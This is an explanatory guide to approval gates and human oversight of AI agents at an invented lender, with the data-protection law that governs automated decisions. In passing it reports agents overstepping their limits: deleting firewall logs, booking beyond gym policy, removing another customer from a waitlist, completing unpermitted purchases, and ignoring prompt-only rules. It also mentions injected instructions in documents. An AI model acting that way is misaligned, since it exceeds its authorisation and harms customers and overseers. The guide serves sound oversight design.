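# When an AI Agent Must Ask First: Consent, Approval and Sign-off for Actions That Affect Customers, Employees and Regulated Decisions

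## What an approval gate is and whose permission it records

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out a task in several steps with limited direction from a person. Firms use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, freeze accounts, turn down loan applications, screen job applicants and rearrange shifts. An approval gate is a point where the software holds the agent's next action until a person permits it. That person might be a customer, a clerk or a director, and permission from one does not replace permission from another.

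Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says in the IMDA *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents have common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, says developers build agents by connecting a language model to databases, memory and other software through which it can affect the world. The ICO excludes chatbots that lack such connections, although some sellers call those agents too. Chan (2026), in *When AI Acts*, uses email to distinguish assisting from acting. Software assists when it drafts an email for someone to check, but acts when it reads the inbox, writes the replies and sends them. Consumer and data protection law then makes the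 firm answerable for what the software sent.

### How an agent acts, and where a gate can hold it

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are programs that send a message, write to a customer database or make a payment. To use a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and the details, such as the number of the order to cancel. Ordinary software then reads that request and runs the tool. The approval gate comes after the model makes the request and before the software runs the tool.

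OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. The developer has marked the tool as needing approval, so the model can still decide to cancel order 123, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the request. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide explains that the run then resumes from the state in which it stopped, so the agent does not have to restart the task. When one agent has passed the job to another, the pause also reaches the first agent in the chain. A gate on a payment tool therefore still holds if the agent that requests the payment is not the one the customer was talking to.

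Since the gate belongs to the tool, it covers only actions taken through that tool. IMDA describes agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would, by scrolling, clicking and typing. Such an agent may pay a refund without calling a refund tool, so the firm has to stop it somewhere else. An instruction in the agent's prompt ("ask before paying more than £50") is a weak substitute. IMDA advises firms to enforce approval in the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions. It also suggests that the system refuse the action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable.

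The firm and its suppliers decide whether there is a gate at all. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the model can find and call tools by itself. The standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it does not require any particular way of asking for approval.

Gates can also be conditional. In ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a person lets an agent spend up to a certain amount and requires it to ask before spending more; a firm can likewise make an agent ask before it opens certain personal information. IMDA points out that for complex work, a reviewer may do better to edit the agent's plan before it starts than to answer yes or no. Gates differ from access controls, which take a tool away from the agent, and from automated checks, which let software decide whether to block an action. They also differ from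 logs, which record what happened for later review. The argument for gates in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is that a person can still prevent harm before an output takes effect. Its publisher, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, therefore gives that period the most weight. An audit the next morning may well find a wrongful loan refusal, but only after the applicant has received the refusal letter.

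### A lender whose agent takes 4,000 actions a day

The example throughout is an invented consumer lender with customers in Britain and the EU. Its agent works on customer accounts, loan applications and the staff rota. On an ordinary day the agent does the following.

| Action | Number a day | Who feels a mistake first |
|---|---:|---|
| Messages and record updates | 2,900 | Customers |
| Fee refunds, averaging £30 | 700 | The lender, or a customer who gets too little |
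| Payment-plan changes | 250 | Customers in debt |
| Loan refusals | 100 | Applicants |
| Account freezes | 40 | Customers who need their money |
| Changes to staff shifts | 10 | Employees |
| **Total** | **4,000** | |

The refunds come to about £21,000 a day. Refusals, freezes and shift changes total 150 actions, under 4% of all actions, but include most of those that could leave somebody without a loan, a rent payment or a day's wages. The actions in the large first row can also cause harm, because, as IMDA warns, a mistake in one step can spread through later ones. An income figure that the agent enters wrongly on Monday can lead to a refusal on Thursday.

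The lender is responsible for all 4,000. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in Britain, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

### Four permissions and one refused loan

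One of the day's hundred refusals involves a nurse in Leeds, already a customer, who applies for £6,000. The agent reads her application and bank transactions, works out a score and proposes to refuse. Four different permissions might appear in the file.

**Consent** is agreement by the affected person, here the nurse, as data protection or consumer law defines it. If she ticked a box letting the lender read twelve months of her bank transactions, she agreed to that use of her information, but not to being refused or to letting software make the decision. Even that consent may be weaker than it appears. The ICO doubts that firms using agents can easily obtain explicit consent for sensitive data, such as health information, unless people have a genuine choice. It also expects complicated data flows to make it harder for firms to honour a withdrawal of consent.

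**Authorisation** is a customer's instruction that allows an agent to act on her account or money within stated limits. Last year the nurse authorised the lender's agent to collect her card repayment each month, up to £200. This lets the agent move money for her, but it does not apply to a refusal, which moves no money and which she did not ask for. People confuse authorisation with consent because both come from the customer, often on the same screen.

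**Approval** is permission from inside the firm for one action or plan, given before it takes effect. A reviewer on the lending team sees the proposed refusal and the score, and presses a button. This proves that the firm allowed the refusal to go out, but it is poor evidence that a person decided anything. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It gives the example of police in Durham, who had the final say over custody but frequently followed a risk-scoring tool. The EDPS is describing how oversight works in practice and disclaims any legal interpretation. The law applies a separate test to determine whether the nurse's loan refusal was a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement.

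**Sign-off** is a recorded decision by a named person who is accountable for the outcome. A record that reads "approved: Lending Operations" shows an approval but no sign-off. Sign-off can also exist without approval. The head of credit may have signed off the scoring rules in March, and so be accountable for them, without anyone having looked at the nurse's file in June. In a case that IMDA reports, the accounting firm PwC in Singapore separates the two roles. One person owns the use of a report-drafting agent and remains accountable for it, while subject specialists review and approve each draft. A small firm may give both jobs to one employee, but the record should still show that the employee did both.

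If the nurse never ticked the box, a careful review and a director's signature show only that the lender deliberated over transactions she had not agreed to share. If she ticked every box but no reviewer saw the case, her agreement does not replace the check the firm was supposed to make. Even if all four permissions are in order, she can still object to the result. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as entitling people who face solely automated decisions to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Those rights belong to her, so a reviewer's approval does not waive them.

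### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People who write about oversight use three phrases to describe the human's role. All three appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote, and the Commission defined them in a footnote to its own paper, published the same day.

*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives the example of a benefits office where the system extracts the facts and drafts a ruling, and an employee validates it, decides and signs. This is the arrangement that needs an approval gate. The Commission adds in its footnote that such intervention "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

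*Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The Commission's definition also covers human intervention during the system's design. Later usage is narrower, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies the term to supervisors who step in only when necessary. If the lender handled its 40 daily freezes this way, each would take effect at once. An analyst might lift a mistaken freeze within the hour, but the customer's rent payment could already have failed.

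*Human-in-command* puts people a level higher. They decide what the system is for, set its limits, and can suspend it or decide not to use it at all. At the lender, this would be the director who caps automatic refunds and can switch the agent off. The director's sign-off covers the cap, so nobody needs to see each refund.

One agent can work under all three arrangements on the same day, depending on the action. IMDA's scale has four levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, it does not ask, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

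These phrases are used loosely, and a firm that relies on them can build the wrong control. The CMA tells businesses to have "a human in the loop", but in its refund example it asks for someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges with customers regularly. That is closer to the Commission's definition of a person on the loop. A compliance officer who read the CMA's phrase in the Commission's sense would require approval before each of the 700 refunds, which the CMA does not ask for. It is safer to write down, for each action, whether it must wait for a person's approval and who that person is.

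### What a gate costs

The lender bought the agent to save staff time. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each request, gates on all 4,000 actions would take 133 hours a day, the work of about nineteen people on seven-hour shifts. Customers would also have to wait, and reviewers would become less attentive long before the last request. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

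According to datos.gob.es, the pressure to reduce human intervention grows as a system improves, but a system that is 99% accurate can still make many errors, or a few with unacceptable consequences. At the lender, 99% accuracy would mean 40 wrong actions a day. If the errors were spread evenly across all actions, seven would be refunds and one would be a loan refusal. Checking every refund would take over 23 hours of staff time and save at most about £210, even if the reviewers caught every mistake. Checking every refusal at the same speed would take three hours and twenty minutes, and one applicant a day would get a loan that the agent had wrongly denied.

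## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The lender cannot have a person approve all 4,000 actions, and leaving them all to the agent would be reckless, so it has to sort them. A spreadsheet with one row for each action is enough. The rows should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually more than the firm bought it to do.

### Listing what the agent can do

The list starts from the agent's tools and permissions. A tool that pays refunds may accept any amount and any bank account. A tool that corrects a customer's address may also be able to change the income on her record. Each possible action gets its own row, even if nobody intends the agent to take it. "Refund" is too broad for one row if it covers both £30 to the customer's usual card and £3,000 to an account she opened yesterday.

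*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a hypothetical example of what a shorter list would miss. A firm gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. If the firm had listed the agent's permissions, someone would have seen that it could delete logs and could have removed that permission.

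The actions of an agent that works through a browser are harder to list, since it can click on whatever an employee can. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends a list of permitted sites and actions, with everything else blocked. IMDA similarly suggests refusing by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that the firm's approval policy doesn't cover. A default like this is necessary because the first version of the list will have gaps.

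The firm has to decide which actions need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to make that decision. An agent that chose when to ask could treat an account freeze as routine and proceed without approval.

### Five questions about each action

Whether an action needs approval should depend partly on how badly it could hurt the person it affects, including any later harm, such as a refusal based on a wrong income figure.

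**Can the firm undo the action?** Undoing an action means putting the affected person back in the position they were in before it. Lifting an account freeze, for example, does not make a rent payment that failed during the freeze go through. IMDA notes that a change is hard to reverse once it has triggered further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

Whether an action needs approval depends partly on its size, meaning both the money involved and the number of people affected. A £10 error is trivial on one account but may not be if it is repeated on every account.

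**How soon would anyone notice?** A customer whose card stops working will call within hours. An applicant the lender wrongly refuses will probably assume the refusal was correct and try another lender, so the first lender may receive no complaints even if the agent gets many refusals wrong.

**Did anyone ask for it?** A customer who requests a refund expects it and can check the amount, but an account freeze usually happens without a request. The request also has to come from the right person. OpenAI tells developers to count only the user's direct instructions as permission, not text the agent finds in an email, a PDF or a web page, however urgent it looks. If a document attached to a loan application contains "close this customer's other account", that does not count as a request from the customer.

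People also ask for a result without asking for everything an agent might do to get it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026, an Australian gym customer's AI assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user wanted a booking but had not explicitly approved the removal.

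### Sorting the actions into four groups

One bad answer can be enough to require approval, because good answers to the other questions do not cancel it. For example, a loan refusal moves no money and the lender could reverse it the next day, but it still needs a reviewer because it can do serious harm that nobody notices.

The lender sorts the agent's actions into four groups. It **forbids** an action by taking the tool or permission away from the agent. It **holds** an action for approval when a mistake could seriously affect someone before the firm could correct it. It allows an action **with later review** when mistakes are easy to correct but worth finding. All other actions are **free**, meaning the agent can take them without approval or later review, though the system still logs them.

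| Action | Effect on a person | Can the firm undo it? | Who would notice, and when? | Did anyone ask? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine message or record update | Usually small | Records yes, messages no | Customer, within days | Often | Free |
| Fee refund to the original card | Small | Yes | Customer, within days | Customer | Later review |
| Payment-plan change | Moderate | Yes, before the next payment | Customer, at the next payment | Customer | Later review |
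| Loan refusal | Large | Partly | Perhaps nobody | No | Held |
| Account freeze | Large | Partly | Customer, within hours | No | Held |
| Shift change | Up to a day's wages | Partly | Employee, before the shift | No | Held |
| Refund to a new bank account | Large if fraudulent | Rarely | Perhaps nobody | Uncertain | Forbidden |
| Change to the agent's own permissions | Potentially every customer | Uncertain | Perhaps nobody | No | Forbidden |

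The lender now holds 150 actions a day for approval, reviews a selection of 950 afterwards and lets 2,900 proceed without review. The one exception in this last group is that when an income figure has contributed to a proposed refusal, the reviewer checks it against the applicant's documents before approving the refusal.

The payment-plan row depends on the fifth question. A customer who asks to pay £80 a month instead of £120 will look at the new plan. Raising her payment to £160 when she hasn't asked would need its own row, and the lender has decided to forbid it.

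### Where official guidance draws the line

IMDA, which revised its framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, suggests four kinds of checkpoint at which an agent should need a person's approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
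- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The firm has to set thresholds, because IMDA does not intend every action that fits its examples to need approval. It offers the examples as things a checkpoint "can include", and elsewhere it describes agents that ask only before payments above a preset amount. Taken literally, the examples would require approval for every message the lender sends and all 700 refunds. The reference to liability would cover still more, since the CMA holds a business responsible for everything its agent does to consumers.

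The checkpoint for unusual behaviour can catch actions that a fixed list would let through. Routine record updates need no approval at the lender, but if an agent opens an employee's pay record while handling a customer's refund, the system can hold just that action. It can also hold the fortieth refund to one customer in a month.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell firms to prevent agents from taking "high impact" actions without prior human approval. They do not define the term, but they give examples of actions for which mistakes have serious consequences: resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. These are security concerns. Refusing a loan does not harm a computer system, so a team that worked only from these examples could fail to require approval for it.

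The agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, rather than giving a definition. They suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Other Australian guidance is no more precise. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* asks Australian government bodies to give people a way to intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions", which could mean stopping an action already under way.

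In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to build them so that they cannot move into riskier tasks on their own. A lender's agent that proposes loan refusals and freezes accounts falls outside that advice, even if a person must approve each refusal and freeze. The lender can confine the agent to gathering documents, or depart from the advice and write down why. It also has to consider the separate approval triggers of the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators.

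### How firms have sorted their own actions

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent. According to IMDA, Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, including password resets and status inquiries, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the request confirms it, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these requests every two weeks. Another 30%, such as repairs to the links between business systems, need an engineer's approval. The agent finds the likely cause and writes up a fix, but cannot carry it out. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software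 into live use.

Dayos defends the lowest tier by saying that every action in it is reversible. An engineer can reverse the change itself, but not always its consequences. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again but can't take back whatever the impostor has read, and two weeks is a long time to wait for the audit. The tier also includes "access requests", while "permission modifications" are in the tier that the agent may not touch, although granting somebody access normally modifies a permission. Labels like these can obscure which tier an action belongs in, which is a reason to describe each action narrowly. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it illustrates how to sort actions without showing that Dayos sorted them correctly.

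Its question about whether a person can realistically review the action is worth asking more widely. If a mistake would be severe and no reviewer could spot it in the time available, requiring approval gives little protection. The firm should forbid the action or change it into something a person can check.

A person can check an agent's work partway through a long task as well as at the end. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read customers' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. IMDA describes a human review after the agents assess the documents, and approval of the final memo. The earlier review can catch a misread salary before the agents use it in the memo. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, the stages at which a candidate can be rejected.

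Firms also have to decide how long an approval lasts. Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, use a coding agent that can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a particular command can be permanent, but the system can request approval again if a later command resembles the approved one but looks suspicious. A lender could apply the same principle to a customer's regular refund, where approval for her usual card should lapse if the request names a different one.

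One approval can also cover a batch of actions. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director authorises each month's payroll in advance. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those terms. This works for payroll because the company knows roughly what the month's salaries will total. The lender could not approve next month's loan refusals in advance, since it does not yet know who will apply.

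The pharmaceutical company MSD classifies whole agents rather than individual actions. It uses five levels of agency, and agents at the higher levels go through a more demanding review before deployment. This helps a firm with many agents decide which to examine first, but it would not be enough for the lender, whose single agent both sends payment reminders and proposes loan refusals.

### What consumer agents ask before they act

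Companies that make agents for the public have also had to decide which actions need approval. OpenAI's guide for developers divides risky actions into three levels. The user must take over for the last step of a password change or to get past a browser's security warning. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or takes an action concerning medical care. Permission in the user's original request is enough for the third level, which includes logging in to a site and uploading files. Under a later, shorter version of the guide, the user should stay in charge of purchases, sending data to anyone else, and any step that is destructive or hard to undo.

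Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude can both operate Chrome for a user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* give different rules for when the same actions need a person's approval.

| Action | OpenAI's advice to developers | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for something | Ask every time | User completes the payment | Forbidden |
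| Creating an account | No separate entry | User does it | Forbidden |
| Deleting data | Ask every time | Ask before modifying data | Permanent deletion forbidden |
| Sending a message | Ask every time | Ask first | Depends on the mode the user has chosen |
| Entering sensitive data | Ask, unless the user has approved that specific use | Ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Ask in every mode; card and identity data forbidden |

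All three companies treat payments as something the agent should not complete on its own. They differ most on messages. In the side panel that Anthropic is now introducing for most customers, software by default reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so the user sees fewer approval requests. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the software compares the action with the user's original request. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves.

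These lists describe how the companies intend their agents to behave, but an agent may not always comply. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" before sensitive steps, and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission. Anthropic's guide contradicts itself. It says that Claude will not pause in the "Skip all approvals" mode, but also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode. A firm that buys such an agent should test whether it refuses the forbidden actions and asks before the protected ones before relying on the list.

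The lists also have a more important limit for the lender: they mainly protect the user, whose money, data and reputation are at risk and whom the agent asks for permission. At the lender, an employee would give permission for actions that could hurt a customer. None of the lists has an entry for refusing somebody a loan or cutting a worker's hours. OpenAI's entry for "representing the user to a third party" comes closest, but it would cover refusal letters and thank-you notes alike.

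### Testing whether a gate is worth its cost

For actions that could reasonably go either way, the lender can compare what a gate saves with what it costs. A gate pays for itself when

**probability of error × harm from an error × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay**

The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The lender has checked a sample of the agent's work and found that 2% of refunds and 3% of freezes are wrong. It assumes a wrong refund costs the full £30. A wrong freeze costs about £600, mostly in missed payments, charges and the customer's lost time. Reviewing a refund takes two minutes of staff time, which costs £1. A freeze takes longer to review, and a fraudster may move money while the freeze awaits review, so the lender estimates the combined cost of review and delay at £6 per freeze.

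| | Refund | Freeze, with attentive review | Freeze, with poor review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of error | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Harm from an error | £30 | £600 | £600 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 13.6% |
| **Harm prevented per action** | **£0.30** | **£9.00** | **£2.45** |
| Review and delay | £1.00 | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| **Net result per action** | **−£0.70** | **+£3.00** | **−£3.55** |

Requiring a person to approve refunds would lose £490 a day. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would prevent only £0.60 of harm per refund, which is less than the review costs. With the same error and catch rates, approval would break even for refunds of £100, and finding this break-even point is one way to choose a spending cap.

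The gate on freezes gains the lender £120 a day if reviewers catch half the mistakes. It loses £142 a day if they catch only 13.6%, a figure from research on human reviewers, and it breaks even if they catch a third. The lender needs to measure what share of mistakes its own reviewers catch before it can tell whether this gate, its most expensive, is worth having.

A poor result does not mean that the agent should freeze accounts unchecked, because the lender could improve the review or make the action less harmful. Without a gate, each freeze carries an expected £18 of harm from error. Poor review reduces that harm to £15.55 but adds £6 in costs, for a total of £21.55. Attentive review brings the total down to £15. If the agent blocked only payments to new recipients, the customer's rent would still go out, and a mistake might cost £100 instead of £600. A gate that caught half of the mistakes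 would then prevent £1.50 of harm per action, less than its £6 cost, so the lender could reasonably let the agent act and check afterwards.

The formula leaves out correct actions that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose a correct freeze saves £400 from fraud, and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct freezes. Since 97% of freezes are correct, those rejections cost an average of £7.76 per freeze. That is more than the £3 the gate was supposed to gain, so a reviewer who looks careful because they reject many requests may still be losing customers' money.

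### Where the cost test gives the wrong answer

The calculation depends on whose losses the lender counts. Most of the £600 falls on the customer. If the lender counted only its own expense, perhaps £40 to handle a complaint, the gate would prevent £0.60 of harm per freeze and would not seem worth its £6 cost. Similarly, the agent at the Australian gym caused its user no loss when it removed another customer from the waiting list. A fair version of the test includes everyone's losses, but the people who bear them seldom have a say in the figures a firm uses.

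The test works poorly for harms that have no sensible price, such as wrongly refusing the nurse a loan. Suppose that 1% of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. If the lender values a wrongful refusal at £150, each review prevents an average of £0.75 of harm, less than the £1 cost of a two-minute review, so the lender stops checking. If it chooses £300, each review prevents £1.50 and the lender checks all one hundred, even though nothing about the nurse's case has changed. The test is even worse for discrimination, because it would let a lender refuse people for their ethnicity as long as review cost more than the harm it prevented.

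The law reserves some decisions for people, or gives the affected person a right to human involvement. In these cases, the firm has to settle the legal question before it calculates anything. If proper review of a refusal takes ten minutes and costs £5, the lender must pay it or stop using the agent for refusals. It can still use the test to compare two lawful ways to carry out the review.

The test also treats each action as a separate event, although an agent can repeat one mistake hundreds of times. An error rate of 2% on 700 refunds a day suggests 14 scattered mistakes. But if the agent misreads one line of a new fee table, it could underpay every late-fee refund by £10. If 70 of the 700 refunds are for late fees, customers lose a total of £700 a day, and each probably loses too little to complain.

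Reviewing all 700 refunds would cost £700, while reviewing 20 at random would cost £20. If the reviewer recognises half of the wrong refunds she sees, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one on the first day and 87% by the end of the second. Once she has found one, the lender can search for the other late fees and correct them together. This calculation assumes that her misses are independent. If she checks the refunds against the same confusing fee table, she may miss every wrong one, however many she reads. It would be cheaper to require approval of the new fee table, with a few worked refunds attached, before the agent uses it.

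## Decisions for which data protection and AI law require a person

Whether a lender may let software refuse a loan without human review depends on which law protects the applicant. Some laws require a person to make the decision before the applicant receives it, and offering an appeal afterwards does not satisfy them. Others let software decide as long as the applicant can bring in a person afterwards.

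The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the lender's EU customers, and an amended British version protects the nurse in Leeds. The EU's AI Act will cover the lender's scoring of EU applicants. The lender has no American customers, but many firms that use agents will have to follow the laws of both California and Colorado, which differ on which decisions require a person.

| Law | Person before the decision? | Challenge afterwards? | Applies from |
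|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the firm relies on a contract or consent | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Only for some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone must be able to intervene; two people must confirm some biometric matches | No | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
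| California's regulations | No | Usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | Yes, after an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

### The EU's prohibition and its exceptions

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the European rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated means. The rule is now Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies when a firm makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether the article covers the lender's refusals therefore depends only on whether they are "solely" automated. EU data protection authorities wrote in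 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. The authorities read this as a prohibition rather than a right that people must invoke, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has since adopted that reading. The lender would therefore break Article 22 with its first automatic refusal, even if the applicant never complained.

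In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for telling drivers too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes software that suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and closed some permanently. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has stopped the practice, which ran from 2018 to 2022. It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

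Article 22 has three exceptions, which let software decide alone if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on data about health, ethnicity and other "special categories".

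"Necessary" is difficult to prove under the contract exception, even though the exception seems designed for lenders. Under the 2017 guidelines, an automated decision is not necessary if the firm has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The lender could have a person spend ten minutes reviewing each of its hundred daily refusals, which would cost £500 a day. A bank with fifty thousand applications a day might persuade a regulator that human reviewers could not keep up, but the lender would struggle to do so.

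Explicit consent is valid only if the applicant can refuse it without losing her chance of a loan. The lender would therefore have to offer a human decision to everyone who refused, so it would still need some reviewers, though fewer.

### When a credit score is already the decision

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument that a firm is outside Article 22 if its software only produces a score and somebody else decides. A German bank had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score had been reached, SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that the decision belonged to its customers, the banks.

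The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score that only SCHUFA could explain.

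The ruling affects the lender if it buys scores, because the bureau that supplies them may now need its own exception under Article 22. It is less clear whether the ruling applies to the lender's own agent, since the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. But a regulator could apply the same reasoning within a single firm. If the lending team refuses nearly everyone the agent scores below the threshold, the score has in practice decided those applications before the reviewer opens the files.

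A high rate of agreement does not prove this on its own. If 1% of the agent's proposed refusals are wrong, perfect reviewers would agree with it 99% of the time, and reviewers who never read a file would agree every time. The lender could not distinguish the two groups from one day's figures. Over twenty working days, perfect reviewers would overturn about 20 of 2,000 refusals, and the others would overturn none. The lender should therefore worry about a month with no overturned refusals, and will need evidence of what its reviewers read as well as what they decided.

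### What the applicant can ask to know

People cannot contest a decision they do not understand, and the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained that phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

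The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had €200 more left each month after bills. A firm that considers the details a trade secret must submit them to the regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's rights. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court used the ruling to order a credit agency to supply a proper explanation within four weeks.

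This duty to explain also matters for the review, because if the lender cannot tell an applicant why the agent gave her that score, its reviewer probably could not have assessed the score either.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed in late 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this would abandon a general ban. The most useful change for lenders is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The lender's ability to review refusals for £500 a day would therefore no longer weaken its case that automation is necessary.

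Member state governments may not accept the change. Their representatives in the Council of the EU received a compromise draft in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, had opposed the new structure for Article 22, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the draft appeared to drop it. In October 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original wording.

The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is easily confused with a separate Digital Omnibus for the AI Act. The separate one became law in July 2026. It postponed duties under the AI Act and did not change Article 22.

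### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain has gone further than the European Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. The ICO called the reform a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). A British firm may now let software make most significant decisions alone without needing an exception.

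The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, requires a firm making those decisions to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The nurse could receive an automated refusal, but the lender would have to tell her about it and provide someone to reconsider it.

Under the Act, these safeguards apply to positive decisions as well as negative ones. Its parallel rules for the police cover decisions with an "adverse" effect, but the general rules omit that word. If the lender later lets its agent grant loans, successful applicants will be entitled to the same safeguards as those it refuses.

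The law still prohibits decisions made without meaningful human involvement if they rely even partly on special categories of data. A firm can easily come within this prohibition, as the nurse's application shows. Her bank transactions may include a union subscription, and trade union membership is a special category. Payments to a clinic might reveal something about her health. If the agent uses such data, a person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to refuse her, unless the lender meets a further condition.

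Her tick in the box may not be enough, because the explicit consent condition requires the decision to rest entirely on data whose use she has explicitly agreed to. She agreed to the use of her transactions, but if the agent also relied on a credit bureau score, she would need to have explicitly agreed to that too. The alternatives are unlikely to cover an ordinary £6,000 loan, because they require a substantial public interest as well as either a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it.

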